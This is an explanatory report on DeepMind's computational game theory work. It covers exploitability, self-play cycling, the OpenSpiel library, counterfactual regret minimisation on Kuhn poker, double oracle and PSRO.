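# Computational game theory at Google DeepMind, from OpenSpiel to Stratego

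## What does it mean to solve a game with hidden information?

Computational game theory is the study of algorithms that work out how to act when the result also depends on what others do. Starting in 2017, a group of researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built a set of general tools for it. This report explains how those tools work and who has used them since.

The tools include the OpenSpiel software library, methods for training and ranking populations of agents, and programs that play Stratego, poker and chess. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a team whose projects ranged from approximating the basic concepts of game theory to training simulated humanoids to coordinate. Most of the work covered here depends on a few definitions, and a coin game can illustrate nearly all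 of them.

### Games, policies and what a player knows

In a normal-form game each player picks one action, everybody at once, and a table gives the payoffs. Matching pennies is about the smallest example worth studying. Two players each show a coin. The row player wins 1 if the coins match, and the column player wins 1 if they differ (the row player's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
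|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs don't have to add up to zero, and the players' interests may partly coincide.

Most games last more than one move, and game theorists draw these as trees called extensive-form games. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the library, defines them using histories. A history is the full sequence of actions since the start, including chance events such as the deal of the cards, and a finished history has a payoff for each player. The player to move may not know which history has occurred. An information state is a set of histories that this player cannot tell apart. In poker, the histories in an information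 state share the player's own cards and the betting so far but differ in the opponent's cards. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, a player sees where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. In chess, every information state contains exactly one history because both players see every move.

Simultaneous moves are also a case of hidden information. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. The first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, then the second player does the same. The players now take turns, but the second still chooses without knowing what the first chose. In matching pennies, which works the same way, the second player has a single information state containing two histories, one for each choice the first player could have written.

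A policy (or strategy) gives the probability of each legal action at every information state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action at each information state, while a mixed policy spreads it over several. A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against the other players' fixed policies. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Solving a game between two players with opposed interests means finding such an equilibrium or, in practice, getting close to one.

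### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

"Close" needs a number. Write $u_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when everybody follows the joint policy $\pi$, and $b_i$ for a best response to the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$. What player $i$ could gain by switching is

$$\delta_i(\pi) = u_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

NashConv adds up these gains over all $n$ players, and exploitability averages them:

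$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi), \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{n}.$$

Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Suppose the row player shows heads 80% of the time and the column player 60%. The coins match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so the row player earns 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 per game on average and the column player loses the same amount. If the row player always showed heads against this opponent, it would earn 0.20, a gain of 0.08. If the column player instead always showed tails against the original row strategy, it would earn 0.60 rather than −0.12, a gain of 0.72. NashConv is the sum of these gains, 0.80, and exploitability is their average, 0.40.

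The row player is ahead and has the more lopsided policy, but has hardly any reason to change it because the gain from punishing a lopsided policy goes to the opponent. A player's current winnings are a poor guide to how vulnerable that player is, so the measure has to include both seats. In a zero-sum game the two current payoffs cancel, leaving the average of 0.20 and 0.60, the amounts a perfect opponent would win from each seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) interpret exploitability this way in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, as the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each side half of the time. If it is zero, no opponent can do better than tie on average. They add that in complex games a low but positive figure tends to go with reliable wins in practice.

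In matching pennies, if the row player shows heads with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, NashConv equals $|2p-1| + |2q-1|$. This is zero only when both players show heads half the time. Any pair of deterministic policies has the maximum exploitability, 1.

The drawback of exploitability is that computing it requires a best response. A program can find one exactly in a small game by traversing the whole game tree. Stratego is too large for this, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, their paper on DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash. Evidence of how well a program plays at that scale has to come from matches.

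### Why chess needs no dice and poker does

In principle, one can solve chess by starting from the finished games and working backwards one move at a time. At each step, the player to move chooses whatever leads to the best result for them. The value of a position depends only on what can happen from there. Some move is at least as good as all the others, so a player loses nothing by always choosing it, even if the opponent knows this in advance.

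Matching pennies with the paper face up is a game of this kind. The second player reads the paper, shows the opposite side and wins every time. This method fails when the paper is face down. Whether the second player should show heads then depends on how often the first player writes heads, and a sensible first player will choose that frequency with the second player's habits in mind. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that no pair of deterministic policies is stable, because the second player would gain by switching whenever the sides match, and the first player would gain by switching whenever they differ. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads half of the time, and the average payoff is zero.

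In games with hidden information, the best action at an information state depends on how likely each of the histories inside it is. Those likelihoods depend on what the opponent does elsewhere in the game, and the opponent's best policy depends on the player's own. So one cannot solve part of the game separately without keeping track of what private information each player could have.

A poker player who bets only with strong hands teaches the opponent to fold to every bet, and one who bets with everything gets called. Equilibrium play therefore includes bluffing with some weak hands, just often enough that the opponent has no profitable rule for when to call. Similarly, a Stratego player who always hid the flag in the same corner would soon lose it. Perolat and colleagues state formally that deterministic choices that maximise the equilibrium value are enough in turn-taking two-player zero-sum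 games of full information, but are theoretically unsound when information is hidden. They cite John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who said that real life consists "of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Many poker decisions still have one right answer, but others require randomising, so a method that can only produce deterministic policies cannot represent the solution.

### Why naive self-play goes round in circles

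The obvious way to find an equilibrium is self-play: train an agent against itself or copies of itself and let both sides improve. In the naive version each player shifts probability towards whatever earns more at the moment. The replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory, describe an idealised learner of this sort:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\big[u(a) - \bar u\big].$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, $u(a)$ is the action's payoff against the opponent's current policy, and $\bar u$ is the player's average payoff. Actions with above-average payoffs become more frequent. The replicator equation is fairly closely related to machine learning. Garrido-Merchán recounts a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin about a simple reinforcement rule, which raises the probability of an action in proportion to the payoff it has just brought. Over any fixed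 period, the rule follows the replicator equation ever more closely as its steps get smaller.

In matching pennies the equation becomes a pair:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -2q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

Under the lopsided policies above, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, the column player shows heads more than half of the time, so the row player drifts further towards heads. Because the row player favours heads, the column player drifts towards tails. Once $q$ falls below one half, the row player does better with tails and starts drifting that way. Once $p$ also falls below one half, the column player drifts back towards heads, and so on.

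The loop does not tighten, because the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant along the path. Its derivative is zero, since the terms cancel. The product is 0.0384 at the starting point and 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players never reach the equilibrium. Each player's probability of heads swings between about 0.19 and 0.81 forever, and exploitability moves between 0.31 and 0.46.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this also happens in games other than matching pennies. Their result covers a family of learning rules, including the replicator dynamics, that maximise accumulated payoff minus a penalty which keeps the policy mixed. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The rules can settle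 only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic. For the replicator dynamics in zero-sum evolutionary games, Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, showed that paths recur in this way if and only if some equilibrium uses every action. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, a paper largely from DeepMind, extended the recurrence result to sequential games with hidden information.

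All of this concerns learners that update continuously. Real learners update in discrete steps, which makes things worse. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights, the step-by-step counterpart of the replicator dynamics, on rock-paper-scissors from a starting point near the equilibrium. After two thousand steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance from the equilibrium, had risen from 0.036 to 1.20. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) tracks blocks of starting points under the same rule in matching pennies. A block centred on the equilibrium grows and twists, and one placed off-centre stretches into a thin band, which is a sign of chaos. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras proved in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) that if the players also draw their moves at random and learn from the draws, they end up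 playing deterministic policies, which are the most exploitable policies in matching pennies.

The failure is easy to miss because an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors against itself has an average return of exactly zero throughout the loop. Its learning curve is therefore flat, which engineers normally take as a sign of convergence. Measuring exploitability reveals the problem.

An old solution is to average the policies from all rounds. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies. After twenty thousand rounds of matching pennies, each player had shown heads 50.25% of the time, very near the equilibrium of 50%. But the policy used in any given round was deterministic, with an exploitability of 1, so the last checkpoint alone would have been the worst kind of policy available. Counterfactual regret minimisation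 (CFR), the standard iterative method for hidden-information games, relies on averages for the same reason. Averaging is easy with a table of probabilities but awkward with neural networks because, as Perolat and colleagues note, averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies. This gave the DeepMind researchers a motive to look for methods whose final policy converges without averaging.

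Such methods exist, so the circling comes from the naive rules rather than the game itself. On a continuous version of matching pennies, Garrido-Merchán started both players at a distance of 1.41 from the equilibrium. Two hundred ordinary gradient steps increased the distance to 3.83. With a look-ahead method, which uses the gradient from one step ahead, the distance fell to 0.52. Theorists now understand this well for games small enough to write as a matrix, with exact feedback, and *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) lists proofs that close relatives of the look-ahead method converge quickly. Another remedy pulls the policy towards a reference policy while it learns. *GARIP* (2026) places regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm that trained DeepNash, in this group.

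### When equilibrium is the right target

Whether an equilibrium is worth computing depends on the game. The case is strong when there are two players with opposed interests. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player, so the game has a single value, and an equilibrium policy secures it against any opponent. If such a game is given as a payoff table, an equilibrium can also be computed in polynomial time, as Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out in *α-Rank* (2019). But an equilibrium policy may fail to exploit a weak opponent; the half-and-half policy earns nothing even from someone who always shows heads. Outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium policies lose their guarantee. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both go for the stag and 3 each if both go for hares, while a hunter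 who goes for the stag alone gets 1. Both going for the stag and both going for hares are equilibria, so a player can follow an equilibrium policy by going for the stag and still get only 1 because the partner went for hares. Computer scientists also regard computing even one equilibrium of a general-sum game as intractable in general. Looser notions such as correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the players, are easier to compute but still leave open which equilibrium to choose. Gemp and colleagues therefore treat equilibria in games with many players and mixed interests as a guide to strategic play that need not give the full answer.

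## What is OpenSpiel and how is it used to solve a game?

OpenSpiel is a free software library, released by DeepMind in 2019, that provides games, learning algorithms and measures such as exploitability through a common interface. Researchers studying single learning agents already had a shared test bed in a collection of Atari video games, and Lanctot and colleagues hoped OpenSpiel would serve the same purpose for agents that learn among other agents. Researchers can use it to test a new algorithm on dozens of games without programming the rules themselves.

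OpenSpiel's core is written in C++ for speed, and Python programs can call it through almost identical functions. Most of the neural network algorithms are in Python. Lanctot and colleagues preferred simple, general code to the fastest possible code. They offer the algorithms as reference implementations for people to learn from and build prototypes on.

### How the library represents a game

A program that uses OpenSpiel works with two kinds of object, called Game and State (*open_spiel Documentation*, 2026). A Game holds the fixed facts, such as the number of players and the highest and lowest possible scores. A State represents one point in a playthrough. In poker, it records the cards dealt and the bets made so far. The program gets the legal actions from the State, applies one, and repeats this until the game ends, when the State holds a payoff for each player.

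OpenSpiel treats random events as moves by an extra player called chance, whose probabilities are fixed and known. A poker game starts with no cards dealt, and chance deals them one at a time. A learning program can draw one deal at random, but an exact algorithm has to go through every possible deal.

A State contains everything, including the opponent's cards, so an agent that learned directly from it would be cheating. The library therefore also supplies the information state in two forms. One is a string, which is the same for every history in the information state. Algorithms that keep a table of probabilities use it to look up the right row. The other is a tensor, an array of numbers that can go into a neural network. In two-player Kuhn poker, the example below, the tensor has 11 entries that encode the player's seat, the player's card and the betting. The library can also convert a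 game with simultaneous moves into an equivalent turn-taking game, as with the face-down paper.

### Size and upkeep

In October 2019 Lanctot and colleagues listed 33 games and 26 algorithms in OpenSpiel. Its *Available games* page now describes about 75 games and omits some recent additions. The games include chess, Go and backgammon, many card games, auctions, negotiation games, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and "mean field" games that approximate very large crowds of players. The *Available algorithms* page has about 60 entries. Some algorithms search ahead in games like chess, some solve small games exactly by linear programming, and others train neural networks or rank finished agents. The maintainers mark about half of the algorithms as thoroughly tested and nearly all the rest as lightly tested.

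The project is active. Its documentation is dated May 2026, and its *Releases* page shows that OpenSpiel had reached version 1.6.11 by January 2026, one of a series of interim releases before version 2.0. The maintainers prepared these releases with Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform where language models play games against each other. In their call for contributions, they say a bug-free library is their highest priority and ask outsiders to help with it.

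However, the OpenSpiel (2025) notes for version 1.6 list the algorithms written in TensorFlow, an older neural network framework, as unmaintained. The same release removed R-NaD, the algorithm used to train DeepNash, and the notes give no reason. Anyone who wants DeepMind's public implementation now needs an older version of OpenSpiel.

### Loading Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a good first game to solve because its exact solution has been known since 1950, when the mathematician Harold Kuhn published it. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player passes or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second folds or calls. If the first player passes, the second can also pass or can bet, and after a bet the first player folds or calls. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

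With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, the game has 30 finished histories but only 12 information states, six for each player. OpenSpiel treats folding as a pass and calling as a bet, so the string "0pb" represents the information state of a player who holds the jack (card 0), has passed, and now faces a bet.

The whole job takes a few lines of Python:

```python
import pyspiel
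from open_spiel.python.algorithms import cfr, exploitability

game = pyspiel.load_game("kuhn_poker")
solver = cfr.CFRSolver(game)
for _ in range(1000):
    solver.evaluate_and_update_policy()
print(exploitability.exploitability(game, solver.average_policy()))
```

The solver starts from a policy that picks each action half the time. Against this policy, a perfect opponent would win an average of 0.5 chips per hand from the first seat and about 0.417 from the second. The policy's exploitability is the average of these two figures, about 0.458. Each pass through the loop runs one round of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), and the last line computes the remaining exploitability.

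### Regret matching

CFR relies on a learning rule called regret matching. The regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the player earned. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock and loses to paper, for a payoff of −1. Paper would have tied for 0, and scissors would have won 1. The regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching adds up the regrets from all rounds so far and plays each action in proportion to its total, so the next policy plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

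Suppose the player then happens to choose scissors and loses to rock. This round's regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, and the policy becomes 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. In general, if $R^t(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$ after $t$ rounds,

$$\pi^{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^t(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R^t(b), 0)}.$$

Actions with negative totals get probability zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random. CFR uses the same rule but compares each action with the average payoff of the current policy, because it can calculate that average instead of sampling a single move.

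Regret matching guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does, at a rate of at worst one over the square root of the number of rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is enough to make the average policies converge to equilibrium, and the proof is short. Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the two players' average policies over all rounds, $u$ the first player's payoff, and $\bar u$ its average over those rounds. Any fixed action earns the same on average against the opponent's sequence of policies as it does against their average. So the first player's average regret for its best fixed action is $\max_a u(a, \bar q) - \bar u$, and the second player's is $\bar u - \min_b u(\bar p, b)$. When we add the two, $\bar u$ cancels:

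$$\max_a u(a, \bar q) - \min_b u(\bar p, b) = \text{NashConv}(\bar p, \bar q).$$

The sum of the two players' average regrets equals the NashConv of their average policies, so if both regrets go to zero, exploitability does too. This argument applies only to the average policies, and the policies of individual rounds can keep cycling.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A poker player cannot apply regret matching directly to whole policies, because even a small game has a huge number of them. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta got around this by running regret matching separately at every information state, a method called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Lanctot and colleagues credit CFR with transforming poker research, since it led to programs that beat top professionals.

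The difficulty is to decide what an action is worth at a single information state. CFR uses the counterfactual value. For player $i$ at information state $s$,

$$q_i(s,a) = \sum_{h \in s} \eta_{-i}(h) \sum_{z} \eta(ha, z)\, u_i(z).$$

Here $h$ runs over the histories in the information state, and $z$ over the finished games that can follow once the player takes action $a$ at $h$. The factor $\eta(ha,z)$ is the probability of getting from $ha$ to $z$ under the current policies, and $u_i(z)$ is the player's payoff. The factor $\eta_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to $h$, assuming the player tries to get there. If this factor also included the probability of the player's own earlier choices, a player who had stopped taking some line of play would learn nothing about it and might never return to it.

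The regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus the average counterfactual value under the current policy. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at the information states, so reducing regret at each information state reduces the total. The proof requires perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

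For example, suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the jack and both players start by acting at random. A bet wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. A pass averages −1.25, because the first player will sometimes call a later bet with the worst card in the deck. The current policy chooses each action half the time, so it averages −0.875, which is 0.375 worse than betting and 0.375 better than passing. Multiplying these differences by the 1/3 chance of being dealt the jack gives counterfactual regrets of +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing, so the new policy always bets the jack.

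The second player now updates too, and starts calling every bet with a queen or king. In the next round, betting the jack always loses 2, whereas passing and then folding would lose only 1. This adds 1/3 to the regret for passing, which rises to 5/24, while the regret for betting stays at 1/8. The first player's next policy bets the jack with probability 3/8. The solver continues adjusting the policies and keeps a running average of them. At each information state, the average gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own choices made that state more likely.

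### Checking the answer

The equilibrium that the average should approach is as follows, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1/3:

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | bet with probability $\alpha$ | pass | bet with probability $3\alpha$ |
| First player, facing a bet after a pass | fold | call with probability $\alpha + 1/3$ | call |
| Second player, after a pass | bet with probability 1/3 | pass | bet |
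| Second player, facing a bet | fold | call with probability 1/3 | call |

The second player's bluff with the jack shows where such numbers come from. After a pass, the second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack a third of the time, so a first player who holds the queen and faces a bet is up against the king three times out of four. Calling loses 2 against the king and wins 2 against the jack, for an average loss of 1, the same as folding. If the second player bluffed more often, the first player should always call with the queen, and if less often, always fold.

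At equilibrium the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, about 0.056, because acting first gives information away. A correct run should therefore end with exploitability close to zero and an expected payoff to the first player close to −1/18. The individual probabilities are a worse check because $\alpha$ can vary, so two correct runs can differ in how often the first player bluffs. Gambit, a separate package that computes equilibria, has a tutorial on moving games between the two libraries and comparing strategies trained in OpenSpiel with its own equilibria.

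### Do the algorithms match their published results?

Most of OpenSpiel's algorithms are reimplementations of methods that other people published first. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) of the Czech Technical University checked these algorithms against the original results. They used an early release, version 0.2.0, and worked mainly with Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The library's default settings were mostly meant for Kuhn poker, and a solver that works on that game may still fail on others, so they often had to search for better settings.

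| Algorithm | How it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CFR and extensive-form fictitious play | exact tables, no neural network | matched with default settings |
| Regression CFR | a network predicts the regrets | beat the original after a change of learning rate |
| Deep CFR | networks learn from sampled parts of the game tree | slightly better than the published result |
| Neural fictitious self-play | networks learn a best response and an average policy | close match, with settings based on a later paper |
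| Exploitability descent | each policy improves against its own best responder | matched on Kuhn poker; the neural version failed on Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a bidding card game |
| Policy-space response oracles | adds policies one by one to a growing set | similar curves, but not an exact match for every variant |
| Regret-based policy gradients | policy gradient methods that use regret in the loss | similar final exploitability on Kuhn poker, different learning curves |
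| Neural replicator dynamics | a neural version of the replicator equation | far better than OpenSpiel's own figures on Leduc poker, just short of the original |

The exact methods worked straight away, and Walton and Lisy recommend them as a first test for anybody adding a new game. The neural methods depended heavily on tuning. The policy gradient methods, for instance, were very sensitive to how many times the program updated its estimate of the payoffs before each change of policy. The neural version of exploitability descent was the clearest failure, as it sometimes did not improve at all on the larger games.

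So the code could reproduce most of the published results, but only after a search that was often aimed at matching them. A user who runs the defaults on a new game can't assume the algorithms will perform as well, which matters whenever a paper uses one of them as a baseline. The maintainers now list neural replicator dynamics as having known problems, but still mark exploitability descent as thoroughly tested.

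### Exact exploitability in larger games

Rudolph and colleagues reviewed more than 20 earlier papers on learning in hidden-information games and found that most of those reporting exact exploitability did so on Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. The largest game with an exact figure was a version of Liar's Dice with 24,576 information states. For larger games, researchers had to estimate exploitability or play their agents against one another. In games with rock-paper-scissors cycles, a win over one opponent is weak evidence that an agent will beat another.

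Results from small games may not carry over to large ones. In Leduc poker, an agent repeatedly visits the same few situations and succeeds by choosing each action with almost exactly the right probability. In a large game, it must play well in situations it has never seen. That is a different skill, and the need for it is the main reason to use a neural network.

The obstacle was the best response calculation. OpenSpiel's general method took 527 seconds on Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice per player. With two five-sided dice each, it ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes. In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues released an add-on package, exp-a-spiel, which does these calculations in 0.45 and 11 seconds respectively. It also covers two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game of connecting opposite edges), played on 3×3 boards, in which players cannot see the opponent's moves.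 Each takes under a minute. The five games have between 6 and 27 million information states, and the largest has about 29 billion game states.

The package gets this speed from the sequence form, which represents each player's policy as a list of numbers, one for every sequence of that player's own actions. This representation is roughly 1,000 times smaller than the game tree. If $x$ and $y$ are the two lists, the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs. $A$ is too big to store, so the program generates it piece by piece and splits the work by the first two moves of the game. The product $Ay$ gives the payoff of each of the first player's sequences against $y$. A single backward pass through that player's information states then finds the best response.

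The package also includes table-based solvers, which can be used to test CFR itself. After 512 rounds on the standard version of hidden-move tic-tac-toe, plain CFR reached an exploitability of 0.011 and fictitious play reached 0.10. Discounted CFR, a variant that gradually reduces the weight of old regrets, reached 0.0004.

Rudolph and colleagues then used the package for a large comparison of neural algorithms, in which ordinary policy gradient methods did best. The package is still a narrow test bed, because four of its five games are closely related and the first player can always win the standard version of hidden-move Hex without randomising. Its speed also depends on code written for these games, so a researcher who adds a new game to OpenSpiel still has to use the slower general method or write fast code for that game.

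## How do policy-space response oracles build a set of strategies?

CFR has to work through every information state, so nobody can run it directly on a game the size of StarCraft. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that instead keeps a short list of complete policies for each player. It works out how often to use each policy, then trains a new one to beat the current mixture. PSRO generalises an older, simpler algorithm called double oracle.

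### Double oracle

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies a robot that must cross a building while an adversary hides sensors along the way. Given the sensor locations, ordinary path-planning software can find the least visible route, and given the route, the adversary can find the best places for the sensors. Since neither side knows the other's choice, both need to randomise. In principle, this is a matrix game with a row for every route and a column for every sensor placement. But two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 columns, and there are far more routes than that.

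An oracle, in this setting, is a subroutine that takes one side's mixture and returns the other side's best response. Double oracle uses one for each player:

1. Give each player a single strategy to start with.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only the strategies found so far.
3. For each player, find the best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
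4. If neither response gains anything, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the small game and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, no strategy in the full game does better against the small game's equilibrium, so that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. The loop has to stop eventually because, as Zhang and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, every round adds at least one new deterministic policy, and a finite game has only finitely many.

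The algorithm may stop early if an equilibrium needs only a few strategies. On one of McMahan and colleagues' maps, the adversary could put a sensor in any of four locations, facing any of eight directions. Four of these 32 placements carried 99% of the probability at equilibrium. On such problems, their algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the full game by linear programming.

Double oracle is not guaranteed to finish in few rounds, however. Zhang and Sandholm constructed a game in which both players name a number and the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. The best response to any lower number is the next one up, so double oracle moves up one number at a time. If the players spell out their numbers in binary, each extra digit adds only a few states to the game but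 doubles the number of rounds. In practice, double oracle and related algorithms usually need tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate.

### A run on rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and both players start with only Rock.

| Strategies found | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | always Rock | Paper | 2 |
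| Rock, Paper | always Paper | Scissors | 2 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | one third each | nothing gains | 0 |

With only Rock available, each player could gain 1 by switching to Paper, so NashConv is 2. Once both players also have Paper, they always play it, because it beats Rock. Each could then gain 1 by switching to Scissors, so NashConv is still 2. The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors uses all three actions, so NashConv drops to zero only once double oracle has found them all.

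NashConv can thus stay flat even as the set of strategies improves, as it did in the second round. With Rock and Paper, a player could choose Rock a third of the time and Paper two thirds of the time. The best reply to this mixture earns only 1/3, so NashConv would be 2/3 if both players used the mixture. The equilibrium of the small game uses the two strategies poorly because it ignores Scissors. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the method by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), explains that in larger games NashConv can even rise from one round to the next.

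### From double oracle to PSRO

Double oracle needs exact payoffs and exact best responses, which are out of reach in a large game. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact payoffs with averages from simulated games and the exact best responses with reinforcement learning. They also allowed rules other than equilibrium for choosing the mixture. PSRO works as follows:

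1. Each player starts with a set containing one policy, which acts at random.
2. The program plays the policies against each other and records their average payoffs in a table. This table is the empirical game, in which choosing a whole policy counts as a single move.
3. A meta-solver reads the table and gives each player a meta-strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's policies.
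4. For each player, the program trains a new policy by reinforcement learning. It draws the opponents from their meta-strategies at the start of each practice game and keeps them until the game ends.
5. The new policies join the sets, the program fills in the missing table entries, and the loop returns to step 3.

If two players have three policies each, the table has nine entries. Adding one policy for each player makes it sixteen, so the program has seven new averages to measure. The opponents' policies stay fixed throughout step 4, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can use any reinforcement learning algorithm.

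Lanctot and colleagues showed that several familiar learning methods are the same loop with different meta-strategies, which are the weights on the opponent's policies. In the table below, the last weight is for the opponent's policy that is still in training, and the others are for its $K$ finished policies, from oldest to newest.

| Method | Opponent that the new policy trains against | Weights |
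|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | the policy still in training | $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$ |
| Iterated best response | the newest finished policy | $(0, \dots, 0, 1, 0)$ |
| Fictitious play | all finished policies equally | $(1/K, \dots, 1/K, 0)$ |
| Double oracle | an equilibrium of the empirical game | calculated from the payoff table |

On rock-paper-scissors, iterated best response goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock forever. Fictitious play avoids this but is slow. Against an equal mixture of Rock and Paper, Paper earns 1/2 and Scissors earns 0, so the next policy is a second copy of Paper. Fictitious play gives every policy equal weight, so it can change the proportions only by adding duplicates. Double oracle can change them directly, so it adds Scissors next.

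But an equilibrium may give some policies zero probability, and then the new policy never practises against them. In the second round above, it would train only against Paper. In a long game, a policy trained this way may play badly in situations that the equilibrium opponents don't bring about. Lanctot and colleagues therefore introduced a meta-solver called projected replicator dynamics, which runs the replicator equation on the payoff table in small steps. Whenever a policy's probability falls below a minimum, the solver moves the meta-strategy to the nearest one that gives every policy at least that minimum. For $m$ policies the minimum is $\gamma/m$, where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With ten policies and $\gamma = 0.4$, each policy is the opponent in at least 4% of the practice games.

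### Agents that can play only with their own partners

In their 2017 paper, Lanctot and colleagues also measured a fault in independent learning. They trained pairs of agents on laser tag, a small grid game in which each agent sees only part of the map. An agent earns a point by hitting another twice with its light beam, and the agent that was hit moves to a new starting place without penalty. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs.

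If $\bar D$ is the average combined score of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44 as a pair. Agents that had trained separately scored 20.03, or 34.2% less, even though they had learned the same game by the same method. Each agent had adapted to the behavior of its training partner, a problem the paper calls joint-policy correlation.

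To reduce it, the researchers used a parallel version of PSRO called deep cognitive hierarchies, named after a model in behavioural economics in which people respond to others who think fewer steps ahead. The user fixes the number of levels in advance, and a separate process trains each player's policy at each level. Policies at higher levels train against mixtures that include the lower ones. The processes run simultaneously and periodically read slightly outdated copies of each other's policies from a shared disk. They also update the meta-strategies from the results of individual games, which avoids storing the payoff table.

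| Laser tag map | Loss with independent learning | Loss with ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% |

(For the middle map, the scores printed in the paper actually give losses of 61% and 13%, which leaves the pattern intact.)

The improvement came with only a small drop in scores between familiar partners. On the smallest map, their score fell from 30.44 to 28.20, while the score between strangers rose from 20.03 to 26.63. On the largest map, the strangers' score nearly tripled, from 5.71 to 15.90. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. Three levels cut the loss on that map to 24.6%, and five cut it to 15.6%. In two other games on the grid, collecting apples and walking to a destination, independent learners lost about 2% or less. The researchers suggest that this is because these tasks require little coordination.

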